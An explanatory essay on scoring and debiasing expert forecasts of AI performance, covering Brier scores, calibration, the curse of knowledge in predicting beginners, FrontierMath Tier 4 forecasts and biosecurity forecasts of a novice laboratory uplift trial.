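# Debiasing expert forecasts of how AI will perform on new tasks

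## What is forecast and how forecasts are scored

Governments, AI companies and safety researchers often want to know what AI systems will be able to do before anyone can measure it, so they usually ask experts in the relevant field. For example, a virologist might estimate how well a model will answer questions about viruses, or a mathematician might estimate when a model will solve research problems. Such estimates can repeatedly err in the same direction, and debiasing procedures are meant to reduce this systematic error. It is less clear whether these procedures work on questions about AI, partly because most experts have made few forecasts that were later scored.

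A typical forecasting question is "Will any AI system score 90% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4 by 31 December 2026?" FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The research group Epoch AI runs it, and Tier 4 is its hardest part, originally 50 research-level problems. People have been betting on nearly the same question on the prediction website Manifold, in a market called *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. Under the market's rules, the highest reported score on the closing date counts, and if Epoch AI releases a new version of comparable difficulty, the score on that version counts instead. Without such rules, people could agree about what happened and still disagree about whether a forecast was right.

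Organisers usually put such questions to two groups, domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts know the field deeply but may have no record as forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 of them every month. They are highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and its operator added them to the pool. The panel includes 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional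 Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Their record is good evidence of general forecasting skill, but because it comes from geopolitics, it is much weaker evidence that they forecast AI well.

### What makes a task novel

The hardest questions concern novel tasks, and people use that phrase for quite different situations.

Sometimes the task is new to every AI system. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. No system had a score on this set until they ran five models on it, so a forecaster had to reason from scores on other tests and a sense of how hard the problems were. One model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%.

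In other cases, the model is familiar but its user is new to the task. For example, a student who has never worked in a laboratory might follow a chatbot's instructions through a procedure. Even if researchers know exactly how well the chatbot answers written questions about that procedure, the result depends on what the student does with the answers. Experts in these cases forecast uplift, the improvement in people's performance that access to an AI system causes. To do so, they have to imagine having little or no experience of the task. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that growing expertise moves people away from the novice's point of view. Experts do misjudge how beginners will perform.

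A task can also be new only to the forecaster. For example, an economist on an expert panel may never have looked at a mathematics benchmark that already has a dozen published scores. This case is easy because the organisers can show the economist the scores. The term "novel task" is best kept for tasks that have no results yet for the AI system or AI user whose performance the expert is forecasting.

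### The Brier score

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 one mathematician gave a 70% chance that some system would reach 90% on Tier 4 by the end of the year, and another gave 20%. It happened in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. The commonest way to score the two forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference:

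- 70% forecast: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- 20% forecast: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

The Brier score is the average, over many questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. For example, if no AI system reaches 90% on a task, forecasts of 70% and 20% that one would do so score 0.49 and 0.04. The score runs from 0 (certain and always right) to 1 (certain and always wrong), and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets exactly 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from two sources are comparable only if they use the same scale.

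Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q, so the expected score is lowest there.

The formula also penalises overconfidence. Larrick and Feiler summarise a large literature as showing that when people are 90% confident, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Their expected score on such questions is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as that of a person who knew nothing and always said 50%. Their expected score would have been 0.21 if they had said 70%.

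A Brier score means little in isolation, because easy questions produce low scores for everyone. A fair comparison uses forecasters' scores on the same questions and ideally includes a baseline forecast from a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

### Calibration and resolution

The score depends on two separate skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, or easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose four forecasters predict how an AI system will do on 20 tasks, of which it will pass 10.

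| Forecaster | Forecasts that the system will pass | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% on every task | Perfect | None | 0.25 |
| Ben | 40% on the ten it passes, 10% on the ten it fails | Poor | Perfect | 0.185 |
| Cleo | 80% on ten tasks, of which it passes eight; 20% on the other ten, of which it passes two | Perfect | Fair | 0.16 |
| Dov | 20% on every task | Poor | None | 0.34 |

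The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how mixed the outcomes are. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast's probability and the share of forecasts at that probability that came true. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all forecasts that came true. The last term is the share of all forecasts that came true times the share that didn't, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all four people. Cleo's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, and Ben's is 0.185 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.185.

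Ben separates the tasks the system can do from those it can't, but he underrates the system. Anyone who knew this could make his forecasts perfect by changing his 40% to 100% and his 10% to 0%. This kind of adjustment can't fix Ada's forecasts, because she gives every task the same probability. But learning how to correct Ben's forecasts takes many of his past forecasts with known outcomes, because small samples can mislead. For example, if a perfectly calibrated person says 70% on ten questions, five or fewer will come true about 15% of the time by chance.

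### Quantile forecasts

Many questions have a numerical answer, such as the best Tier 4 score at the end of the year, and experts often forecast it by stating quantiles. A 5% quantile of 41 means the forecaster sees a 5% chance that the result will be 41 or lower. The forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below the 50% quantile, or median, and has a 5% chance of being above the 95% quantile. The range from the 5% to the 95% quantile is a 90% interval. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one result in ten falls outside these intervals.

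On 9 May 2026, for example, Manifold traders, presumably few of them mathematicians, put 4% on a best score below 40, 57% on one below 70, and 4% on one of 90 or more. Spreading the probability evenly within each band gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of roughly 41, 68 and 89. The actual best score was 97.6, above the 90% interval. One miss proves little, because a well-calibrated 90% interval misses about one time in ten.

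Statisticians score a quantile by multiplying its distance from the outcome by a weight that depends on whether the outcome is above or below it. For a 95% quantile, the weight is 0.95 if the outcome is above and 0.05 if it is below. The outcome was 8.6 points above the traders' top quantile of 89, so the penalty is 0.95 × 8.6, or about 8.2 points. The penalty for an outcome the same distance below would have been about 0.4.

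Murphy and colleagues ask for 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which give a much narrower range, and half of all results should fall outside it. Their median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, with a 25% quantile of 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

One person's uncertainty is easy to confuse with disagreement within a group. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of their experts expect AI to saturate FrontierMath by 2030. That figure is the share of experts whose median forecast for the easier Tiers 1–3 was 90% or higher, not the probability that experts assign to saturation. Across their questions, about half of the total variation came from individual uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

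### Bias, noise and missing information

When a forecast misses, the cause may be bias, noise or missing information, and debiasing treats only bias.

If three experts forecast a benchmark score at 30, 40 and 50, and the result is 60, their average is 20 points too low, which is bias. The forecasts also vary around that average, which is noise. Their mean squared error is 467, of which 400 comes from bias and 67 from noise. Averaging the three forecasts removes the noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

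One person's judgments can also be noisy. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments, and the models almost always did better than the clinicians on new cases. Each model used only its clinician's usual weighting of the evidence, so Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians applied their own rules inconsistently.

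Missing information causes the error that remains when a forecaster is neither biased nor noisy. Someone who correctly puts 70% on an event still expects a Brier score of 0.21. In May, the Tier 4 traders lacked at least one important fact, which was how many of the test's problems were faulty. On 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Even a perfect mathematician might have struggled to reach 90% on the uncorrected test, so the 4% chance that traders gave to such a score may be weaker evidence of bias against AI than it seems.

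If an expert gives a 20% probability to an event that then happens, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the expert tends to forecast too low, was erratic that day, or gave the right probability.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between the cues an expert can notice and what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

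Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive. Long-range political forecasting does not meet the regularity condition. Philip Tetlock found that political experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein attribute this more to the environment than to the experts.

Kahneman and Klein add that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud. Similarly, a mathematician may judge very well how hard a problem is for other mathematicians but have no particular skill at judging how hard it is for a model. We can't detect this from the mathematician's confidence, since Kahneman and Klein find confidence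 an unreliable guide to accuracy.

Their conditions apply to intuition, and experts can also analyze data. But where cues are weak, simple rules tend to outperform people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical predictions. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. This is a good reason to compare every expert's forecast with a baseline forecast.

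Both conditions are hard to meet when forecasting AI, as Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark shows. Epoch AI added the tier in July 2025 because models were getting too good at the others. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3% that month, with most leading models at zero. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), says Epoch AI's website suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Later models reached 19%, then 38%. By 12 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, AI systems had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated.

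The first and last of those scores come from different versions of the test because of the June revision, but the repair explains only a little of the rise. At launch, models had collectively solved three problems. Even if we exclude all 19 faulty problems and assume the three solved problems were among the remaining 31, the starting score is about 10%.

An expert who judged by how hard the problems were for people would have been badly wrong about Tier 4, but would have done well that month on the Erdős conjectures, where the same model solved 2 of 68. Because human difficulty was a good guide to the model's performance on only one of these two sets of hard mathematics problems, it gives experts little consistent pattern to learn from.

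Experts also get poor feedback on their forecasts. Many of the panel's questions are about 2030 or 2040, so the experts will have forgotten their reasoning long before the answers arrive. Early results can also mislead. The three solutions from 2025 relied on assumptions that happened to be correct but that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, similarly said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. A correct answer in 2025 was therefore weaker evidence of mathematical ability than one in 2026. A saturated test gives no more feedback, so what experts learned from forecasting Tier 4 scores is now useful only if it carries over to another test.

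## Experts predicting how beginners will perform

A virologist who forecasts uplift in a laboratory trial has to judge how hard students will find steps that virologists carry out without thinking. Psychologists were studying this kind of judgment long before chatbots. In a typical study, people who know a task predict how long beginners will take, and the experimenters then time beginners doing it. The experts tend to predict too little time. This is one form of the curse of knowledge, the tendency of knowledgeable people to misjudge how people without their knowledge will perform.

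### Hinds's mobile phone experiment

The best-known study is Pamela Hinds's *The curse of expertise* (1999). When many people had never used a mobile phone, Hinds asked experts, people with intermediate skill and novices to predict how long novices would take to learn tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The experts made larger errors than the intermediate group. According to Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein's *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (2010), Hinds attributed the experts' errors to their failure to recall the difficult period at the start of learning.

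Experts may differ from other people in more than what they know, so in a second study Hinds varied people's expertise herself. Those with more expertise again made worse predictions, which makes it likely that expertise caused the error.

The most notable result in Hinds's study is that people with moderate experience predicted beginners' performance accurately, presumably because they know what the task involves and still remember finding it hard. People sometimes cite the study instead for the claim that experts predict worse than novices.

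Popular retellings disagree about the direction of the error. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) describes what seems to be the same study, in which experienced salespeople gave estimates "about twice as long as it actually took". OpenSesame, an online-course company, says that experts underestimated the time and that greater expertise made the underestimate worse. OpenSesame has the direction right. Hinds designed her corrections to reduce underestimation, and psychologists who later studied how experience affects time estimates cite her for a shift from overestimation to underestimation. The factor of two is unreliable in either direction.

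Hinds mainly tried to correct the experts by asking them to recall learning the skill themselves and by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither helped. OpenSesame mentions that when Hinds asked people to break the task into steps, the experts named as many steps as the beginners did. This may explain why the list failed. The experts may have remembered every part of the task but misjudged how long a beginner would be stuck on each one, which the list didn't cover.

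### A formula for the error

The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber proposed a simple model of the curse of knowledge in 1989. They were interested in markets, where a well-informed person often has to guess what a less-informed person believes, and their experiments started from predictions that 51 business students had made about the earnings of eight real companies. In the model, the informed person's guess is a weighted average:

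prediction = w × (what the informed person expects) + (1 − w) × (what the uninformed person would expect)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At 0, informed people set their own knowledge aside completely and predict the other person correctly. At 1, they assume everyone knows what they know.

The same formula can describe predictions of how long a task takes. If an expert does a task in 10 minutes, a beginner needs 30, and w is 0.5, the expert would predict 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 minutes for the beginner, which is 10 minutes too short.

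The curse can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose the expert takes 10 minutes on each of two tasks, and beginners need 20 minutes for one and 60 for the other. With w at 0.5, the expert predicts 15 and 35 minutes, which ranks the tasks correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 40 minutes to 20. With w at 1, both predictions are 10 minutes, and the expert can't tell which task is harder for a beginner.

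If we knew w, we could correct the prediction by subtracting w times the expert's own time and dividing the result by 1 − w. In the first example, this gives (20 − 5) / 0.5 = 30 minutes, the true figure. But using the wrong w can make the forecast worse. If the expert's real w is 0.25, the prediction will be 25 minutes, and a correction that assumes 0.5 will turn it into 40, which is 10 minutes off instead of 5. To estimate w, the organisers need several tasks on which they know both the expert's prediction and the beginners' actual times.

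The formula also assumes that experts already have an accurate idea of the beginner's time but don't give it full weight. If they have no such idea, they can't reach the right answer by ignoring what they know.

### Projecting one's own knowledge

Psychologists disagree about what causes the curse of knowledge. The most familiar explanation is that people project their own knowledge onto others. They start from how easy the task is for them, adjust towards the beginner's point of view and stop too early. In the formula, w measures the missing part of the adjustment.

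Similarly, people who learn how an event turned out have trouble reconstructing what they believed before, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Projection could also explain why teachers of many subjects and age groups overestimate what their students know. If projection is the main cause, people who rely less on their own experience should predict better.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, tested this with 40 trivia questions. They knew how hard the questions were because 100 students had already answered them without preparation. The success rate averaged 44% and ranged from 2% to 89% across questions.

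In the first experiment, another 131 students answered each question, saw the correct answer and then estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. They went through all 40 questions three times.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the students themselves got right | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average estimate of how many others would know the answer | 53% | 55% | 57% |
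| Average overestimate, in percentage points | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Correlation between estimates and actual difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Tullis and Feder measure calibration by the average overestimate and resolution by the correlation. Both got worse as the students learned the answers, even though the students were told to imagine people who had not studied.

However, the students' estimates for other people rose by only 4 points between the first and last rounds, while their own scores rose by 45. The formula gives a w of about 0.09 for these changes, so the students mostly did discount what they had just learned.

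Most of the overestimate was there from the first round, when the students had seen each answer only once. Some of it may come from the scoring, because Tullis and Feder counted only correctly spelled answers as correct, and students may not allow for spelling mistakes when they estimate how many people know an answer. The scoring can't explain why the overestimate grew from round to round.

### Losing the clues to what is hard

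Tullis and Feder instead favor the explanation that resolution falls because learning removes the clues to which questions are hard. When people first see a question, whether they can answer it and how long they take are fairly good signs of how other people will do. Once they have studied the answers, they get most questions right quickly, including the hard ones, so their own performance is then little help in predicting how others will do.

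The students seem to have noticed this. Tullis and Feder used regressions to measure how strongly each student's estimates followed these two clues and how strongly the clues were related to actual difficulty. Both fell from round to round, but the students' reliance on the clues fell faster. They had nothing better to use, so their estimates became noisier.

In the second experiment, the students saw the answers to half of the questions. Their overestimates grew only on that half, which is good evidence that learning the answers raised their estimates.

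Resolution fell on both kinds of question, but the evidence for this is weak. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, were slightly below 1, so they favour neither. Seeing the answers also helped students tell hard questions from easy ones, perhaps because an obscure answer is itself a sign of a hard question. Some knowledge can therefore help, which fits the good performance of Hinds's intermediate group.

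In the other two experiments, people didn't have to answer a question before judging it. In the third, students saw each question, with or without its answer, and estimated how many others would know the answer. They learned a lot, scoring 76% on a final test for the questions shown with answers and 33% for the rest. Yet neither the calibration nor the resolution of their estimates changed much over the three rounds. This suggests that forecasters should estimate first and try the task later, but it rests on a comparison between separate experiments.

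In their fourth experiment, Tullis and Feder had 352 students study some questions up to three times and others not at all. Half then answered each question just before estimating how many others would know the answer, and the other half made all their estimates before answering any questions.

The students who estimated first gave their own knowledge less weight (0.48 against 0.55), and their overestimates grew somewhat less with study. But they were no better at telling hard questions from easy ones (the correlations with actual difficulty were 0.47 and 0.48).

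Tullis and Feder conclude that the main problem is a shortage of good clues about other people, and that relying too much on oneself matters less. Their fourth experiment supports the claim about clues better than the claim about relying on oneself. Students in both groups gave their own experience much more weight than the roughly 0.35 it should have had, and estimating first closed only a little over a third of that gap. A method that closed the whole gap might have improved students' resolution, so relying too much on oneself may still be part of the problem.

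The students also had an advantage over real experts, because they had learned the answers only minutes earlier and knew exactly where they had learned them. Tullis and Feder think experts would find it harder to discount their knowledge, because they would first have to work out which parts of it other people share. Larrick and Feiler give another reason to expect this. With practice, steps that a learner performs consciously become automatic, and experts lose awareness of how to break their skill into steps.

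### Remembering practised tasks as short

A third explanation is that experts remember tasks as having taken less time than they did. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that people overestimated the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimated that of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting.

The same two researchers had earlier studied the effect of practice by having students fold origami rabbits. They took away the students' watches and timed them secretly. In the first experiment, 45 students each made three rabbits. Those who predicted the time beforehand, from the instructions and a sample rabbit, gave a median estimate of 20 minutes but took 11. Those who estimated it afterwards thought it had taken 10 minutes, when it had taken 13.5.

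The students who had never made the rabbits overestimated how long the task would take. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation for why people underestimate task times, which is that they imagine everything going well and ignore their memories of similar tasks. If that were the reason, people with no such memories should underestimate the most.

In the second experiment, 544 students made one, three or nine rabbits. Some then estimated how long this had taken, and others predicted how long three more would take. On average, students who had made one rabbit slightly overestimated the time, those who had made three underestimated it, and those who had made nine underestimated it the most. Practice affected memories and predictions in the same way, as we should expect if people base their predictions on their memories.

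Practice made the students' predictions more biased but less noisy, and overall they were closer to the truth. The average error in predicting the next three rabbits was 2.9 minutes for students who had made one rabbit, 1.9 for those who had made three and 1.4 for those who had made nine. Part of this improvement came from the practised students working faster, so the times they were predicting were shorter. As a share of the typical time taken, the error fell from about half to about two fifths.

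The origami results may explain why Hinds's experts gained nothing from thinking back to their own learning. If they already remembered learning as quicker than it was, recalling it would not lengthen their predictions. But making nine rabbits takes less than 20 minutes, and the students were predicting their own times. For this explanation to hold, we also have to assume that experts use memories of their own learning to judge how long a beginner will take.

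### Beginners misjudge their own learning

Beginners also make systematic errors when they predict their own performance, so asking them instead of experts to avoid the curse of knowledge would introduce other biases. Billeter (2008) describes an "all-thumbs effect", in which people who have just tried a new skill for the first time underestimate how quickly they will improve.

Billeter and colleagues asked 48 people to trace a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror. After reading the instructions, participants predicted how many stars they would trace correctly in each of four five-minute rounds. They then practised for two minutes and predicted again. On average, they overestimated their first-round score by 2.7 stars before practising and underestimated it by 1.2 afterwards.

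Participants were further off about their improvement. The learning curve that Billeter and colleagues fitted rises from about 6 stars in the first round to about 17 in the fourth. Participants expected to improve by only about 5 stars over the four rounds when asked before practising, and by only about 3 when asked after. Their predictions for the next round were not accurate until just before the last round.

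The participants had a small incentive to be accurate. They rolled a die for each round, and if they rolled a six, they lost 25 cents for every star their prediction was off by.

Billeter and colleagues explain this as projection in the other direction. People who have just struggled with a task can't imagine finding it easy, just as experts can't imagine finding it hard. Both groups assume that someone at a different stage, including their own future self, will experience the task as they do now.

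Errors in the forecasts beginners make before trying a task are harder to predict. The star tracers expected to do better than they did, while the origami students expected to take almost twice as long as they took, so an organiser can't assume that beginners are always too optimistic or always too pessimistic. Beginners are also poor at forecasting how a group will perform after several weeks of training, because their first attempt can make them too pessimistic about later progress.

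### Corrections that failed and corrections that may work

Several obvious remedies have failed in experiments. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which warning people about the curse of knowledge, or telling them to concentrate on the other person's perspective, did not reduce the error. In a study of accounting decisions, rewards and penalties meant to make people ignore their private knowledge made no difference either. Hinds's list of beginners' problems and her request that experts recall their own learning also failed. People predicting how long they will take to finish a task have had little success with similar exercises, such as imagining different ways the task could go, looking at it as an outside observer would, or recounting how long past tasks took.

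Most of these remedies ask people to think harder about information they already have. They would work if experts had an accurate picture of beginners but neglected it. The other two explanations imply that experts have no such picture or have a wrong one, which would explain why extra effort and money don't help.

If projection is the main cause, experts should give their own knowledge less weight. They could forecast beginners' results before attempting the task themselves, as in Tullis and Feder's last two experiments, or the organisers could measure w and correct the forecasts afterwards. Forecasting first adds no work, but the evidence so far suggests that it improves calibration only slightly and doesn't improve resolution.

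If learning removes experts' clues to how beginners will perform, experts need new ones, and the best come from watching beginners. For example, organisers could show the expert how many beginners failed at each step of a similar procedure. Tullis and Feder did not test this, but it follows from their argument.

If the problem is memory, experts need records of how long tasks actually took. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) tested this remedy in three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*. In the first two, they told students how long a similar task had taken them, then asked them to predict how long they would take to count paper or write an essay. In the third, they told people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades how long a task had taken others on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three.

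These participants were predicting their own times, so the experiments don't show that experts would use such figures well when predicting beginners. There is also some evidence that people ignore figures like these. When Billeter gave people information and let them revise their predictions of how fast they would learn, they stuck to their pessimistic forecasts. But organisers who have beginners' actual times can use the average as a baseline forecast themselves and ask the expert only whether the new group or task differs in some important way.

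This is harder when the task is novel, because nobody has been timed doing it. Roy and colleagues found that giving students times from a similar task still helped. For a laboratory procedure that no beginner has yet tried with a chatbot, the closest equivalent might be the results of beginners who used a textbook, or who used a chatbot on an easier procedure. The expert would then only have to estimate how much the change of aid or procedure matters. Beginners' results are a much less reliable guide to how an AI system will perform alone, since what people find difficult may be easy for a machine.

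## Biology experts forecasting AI results in their own field

Biologists have forecast how well large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would do alone on a written test, and how well beginners would do in a laboratory with an LLM's help. Results from 2025 showed that the test forecasts were far too low and the laboratory forecasts far too high. A correction that simply raised experts' forecasts about AI would have made the test forecasts more accurate but the laboratory forecasts less accurate.

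### The virology test

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Respondents also estimated when AI would gain various abilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed the test, which has questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it.

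The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, only months after the survey. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes some of the abilities as arriving "in the months after they were surveyed".

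Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. But the generalists, who were superforecasters, made much the same mistake, so this case is poor evidence that domain knowledge makes forecasts worse.

Some of the error may have come from missing information. Williams and colleagues compared o3 with the virologists only after the survey, so respondents had to guess both how fast AI would improve and how well the best team would score. About three dozen leading experts took portions of the 322-question test and averaged only 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Teams of top virologists did much better, but anyone who assumed that specialists would get nearly everything right would have overestimated the score AI had to match and predicted too late a date. Organisers can remove this part of the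 error by measuring the human score first and showing it to the forecasters.

Checking these forecasts early also exaggerates the bias. Most experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so in 2025 the only errors we can see are forecasts that were too late. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably reached one more ability on the list by 2025, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The experts were wrong about these two abilities, but that doesn't show how often they expected abilities too early. If some of the others take until 2050, nobody will know for many years.

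The experts treated AI matching the top team as a distant possibility. This error mattered because they also thought such a result would multiply the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by five. Their median estimate of that risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Answering questions about failed experiments is very different from doing experiments. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 to measure how much AI helps beginners with lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

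The organisers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using LLMs. The organisers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without their usual safety filters. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group.

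Participants worked alone, without an instructor, for 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial had five tasks. Three "core" tasks together represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three.

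| Task | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row are five people out of 76 and four out of 77. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest was cell culture, with a p-value of 0.059. If AI made no difference, there would be a 5.9% chance of seeing a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant.

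Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. Its best estimate is that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but both indicate that mid-2025 AI was no great help. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that with about 76 people per group and a success rate of about 6%, one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

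### The forecasts

In August 2025, Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial, and the institute collected predictions before the results were in. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Each predicted what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had made their own prediction from simulations based on a pilot, to decide how many people to recruit.

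| | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

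Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between these forecasts and the result. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the median superforecaster predicted, four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed less than 1% of the time. The other forecasts in that column are even less consistent with the result. However, the superforecasters' 8% for the internet-only group was very close, since it implies six successes and there were five.

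The trial designers misjudged two of the three tasks even though they had more information than anyone else, having consulted experts and watched people attempt the tasks in a pilot. For the internet-only group, they assumed success rates of 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in molecular cloning and 42% in virus production. The real rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. Their estimate for cell culture was almost exactly right, but the other two were more than three times the real rates. Low success on those two tasks also limited the share of people completing all three, since failing any one rules a person out.

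Hong and colleagues write that cell culture went much better than anticipated, although the result was nearly the same as their planning figure. They may have in mind the common view that beginners can't learn this skill without a teacher beside them. No single correction would have fixed all three of their assumptions. Dividing each by three would have corrected two but made the cell culture figure much too low.

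### Did the virologists show the curse of knowledge?

The best evidence that the virologists overestimated beginners is their forecast for the internet-only group, which was more than four times too high. No one in that group had AI, so the forecast was purely about beginners. Hinds's experts were too optimistic about beginners in the same way. The overestimates were also largest among the virologists, who presumably knew the laboratory work best, and smallest among the superforecasters, who presumably knew it least.

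The weighted-average formula for the curse of knowledge gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a virologist is nearly certain of being able to complete all three tasks in eight weeks. A forecast of 30% when the truth is 6.6% then implies a weight of about 0.25 on the virologist's own ability, since 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 6.6 is about 30. That is well below the roughly 0.5 that students in Tullis and Feder's last experiment gave to their own experience. So the virologists could have set aside most of what they knew and still forecast far too high, because beginners' real success rate was so close to zero.

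The comparison between the groups is less reliable, partly because only 17 virologists took part. Parry and colleagues tested whether the virologists' forecasts differed from everyone else's and got p-values of 0.179 for the internet-only group and 0.065 for the AI group. When they compared superforecasters with all the domain experts together, the p-values were 0.727 and 0.239. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. They used t-tests, which compare means, and a few extreme forecasts can distort the mean of a small group, so the tests are poor evidence for or against a difference between medians.

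Parry and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling their respondents at random and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest median, the biosecurity experts the next lowest and the virologists the highest. The researchers call this ordering robust, which seems generous because the order could have been different in nearly a quarter of the samples.

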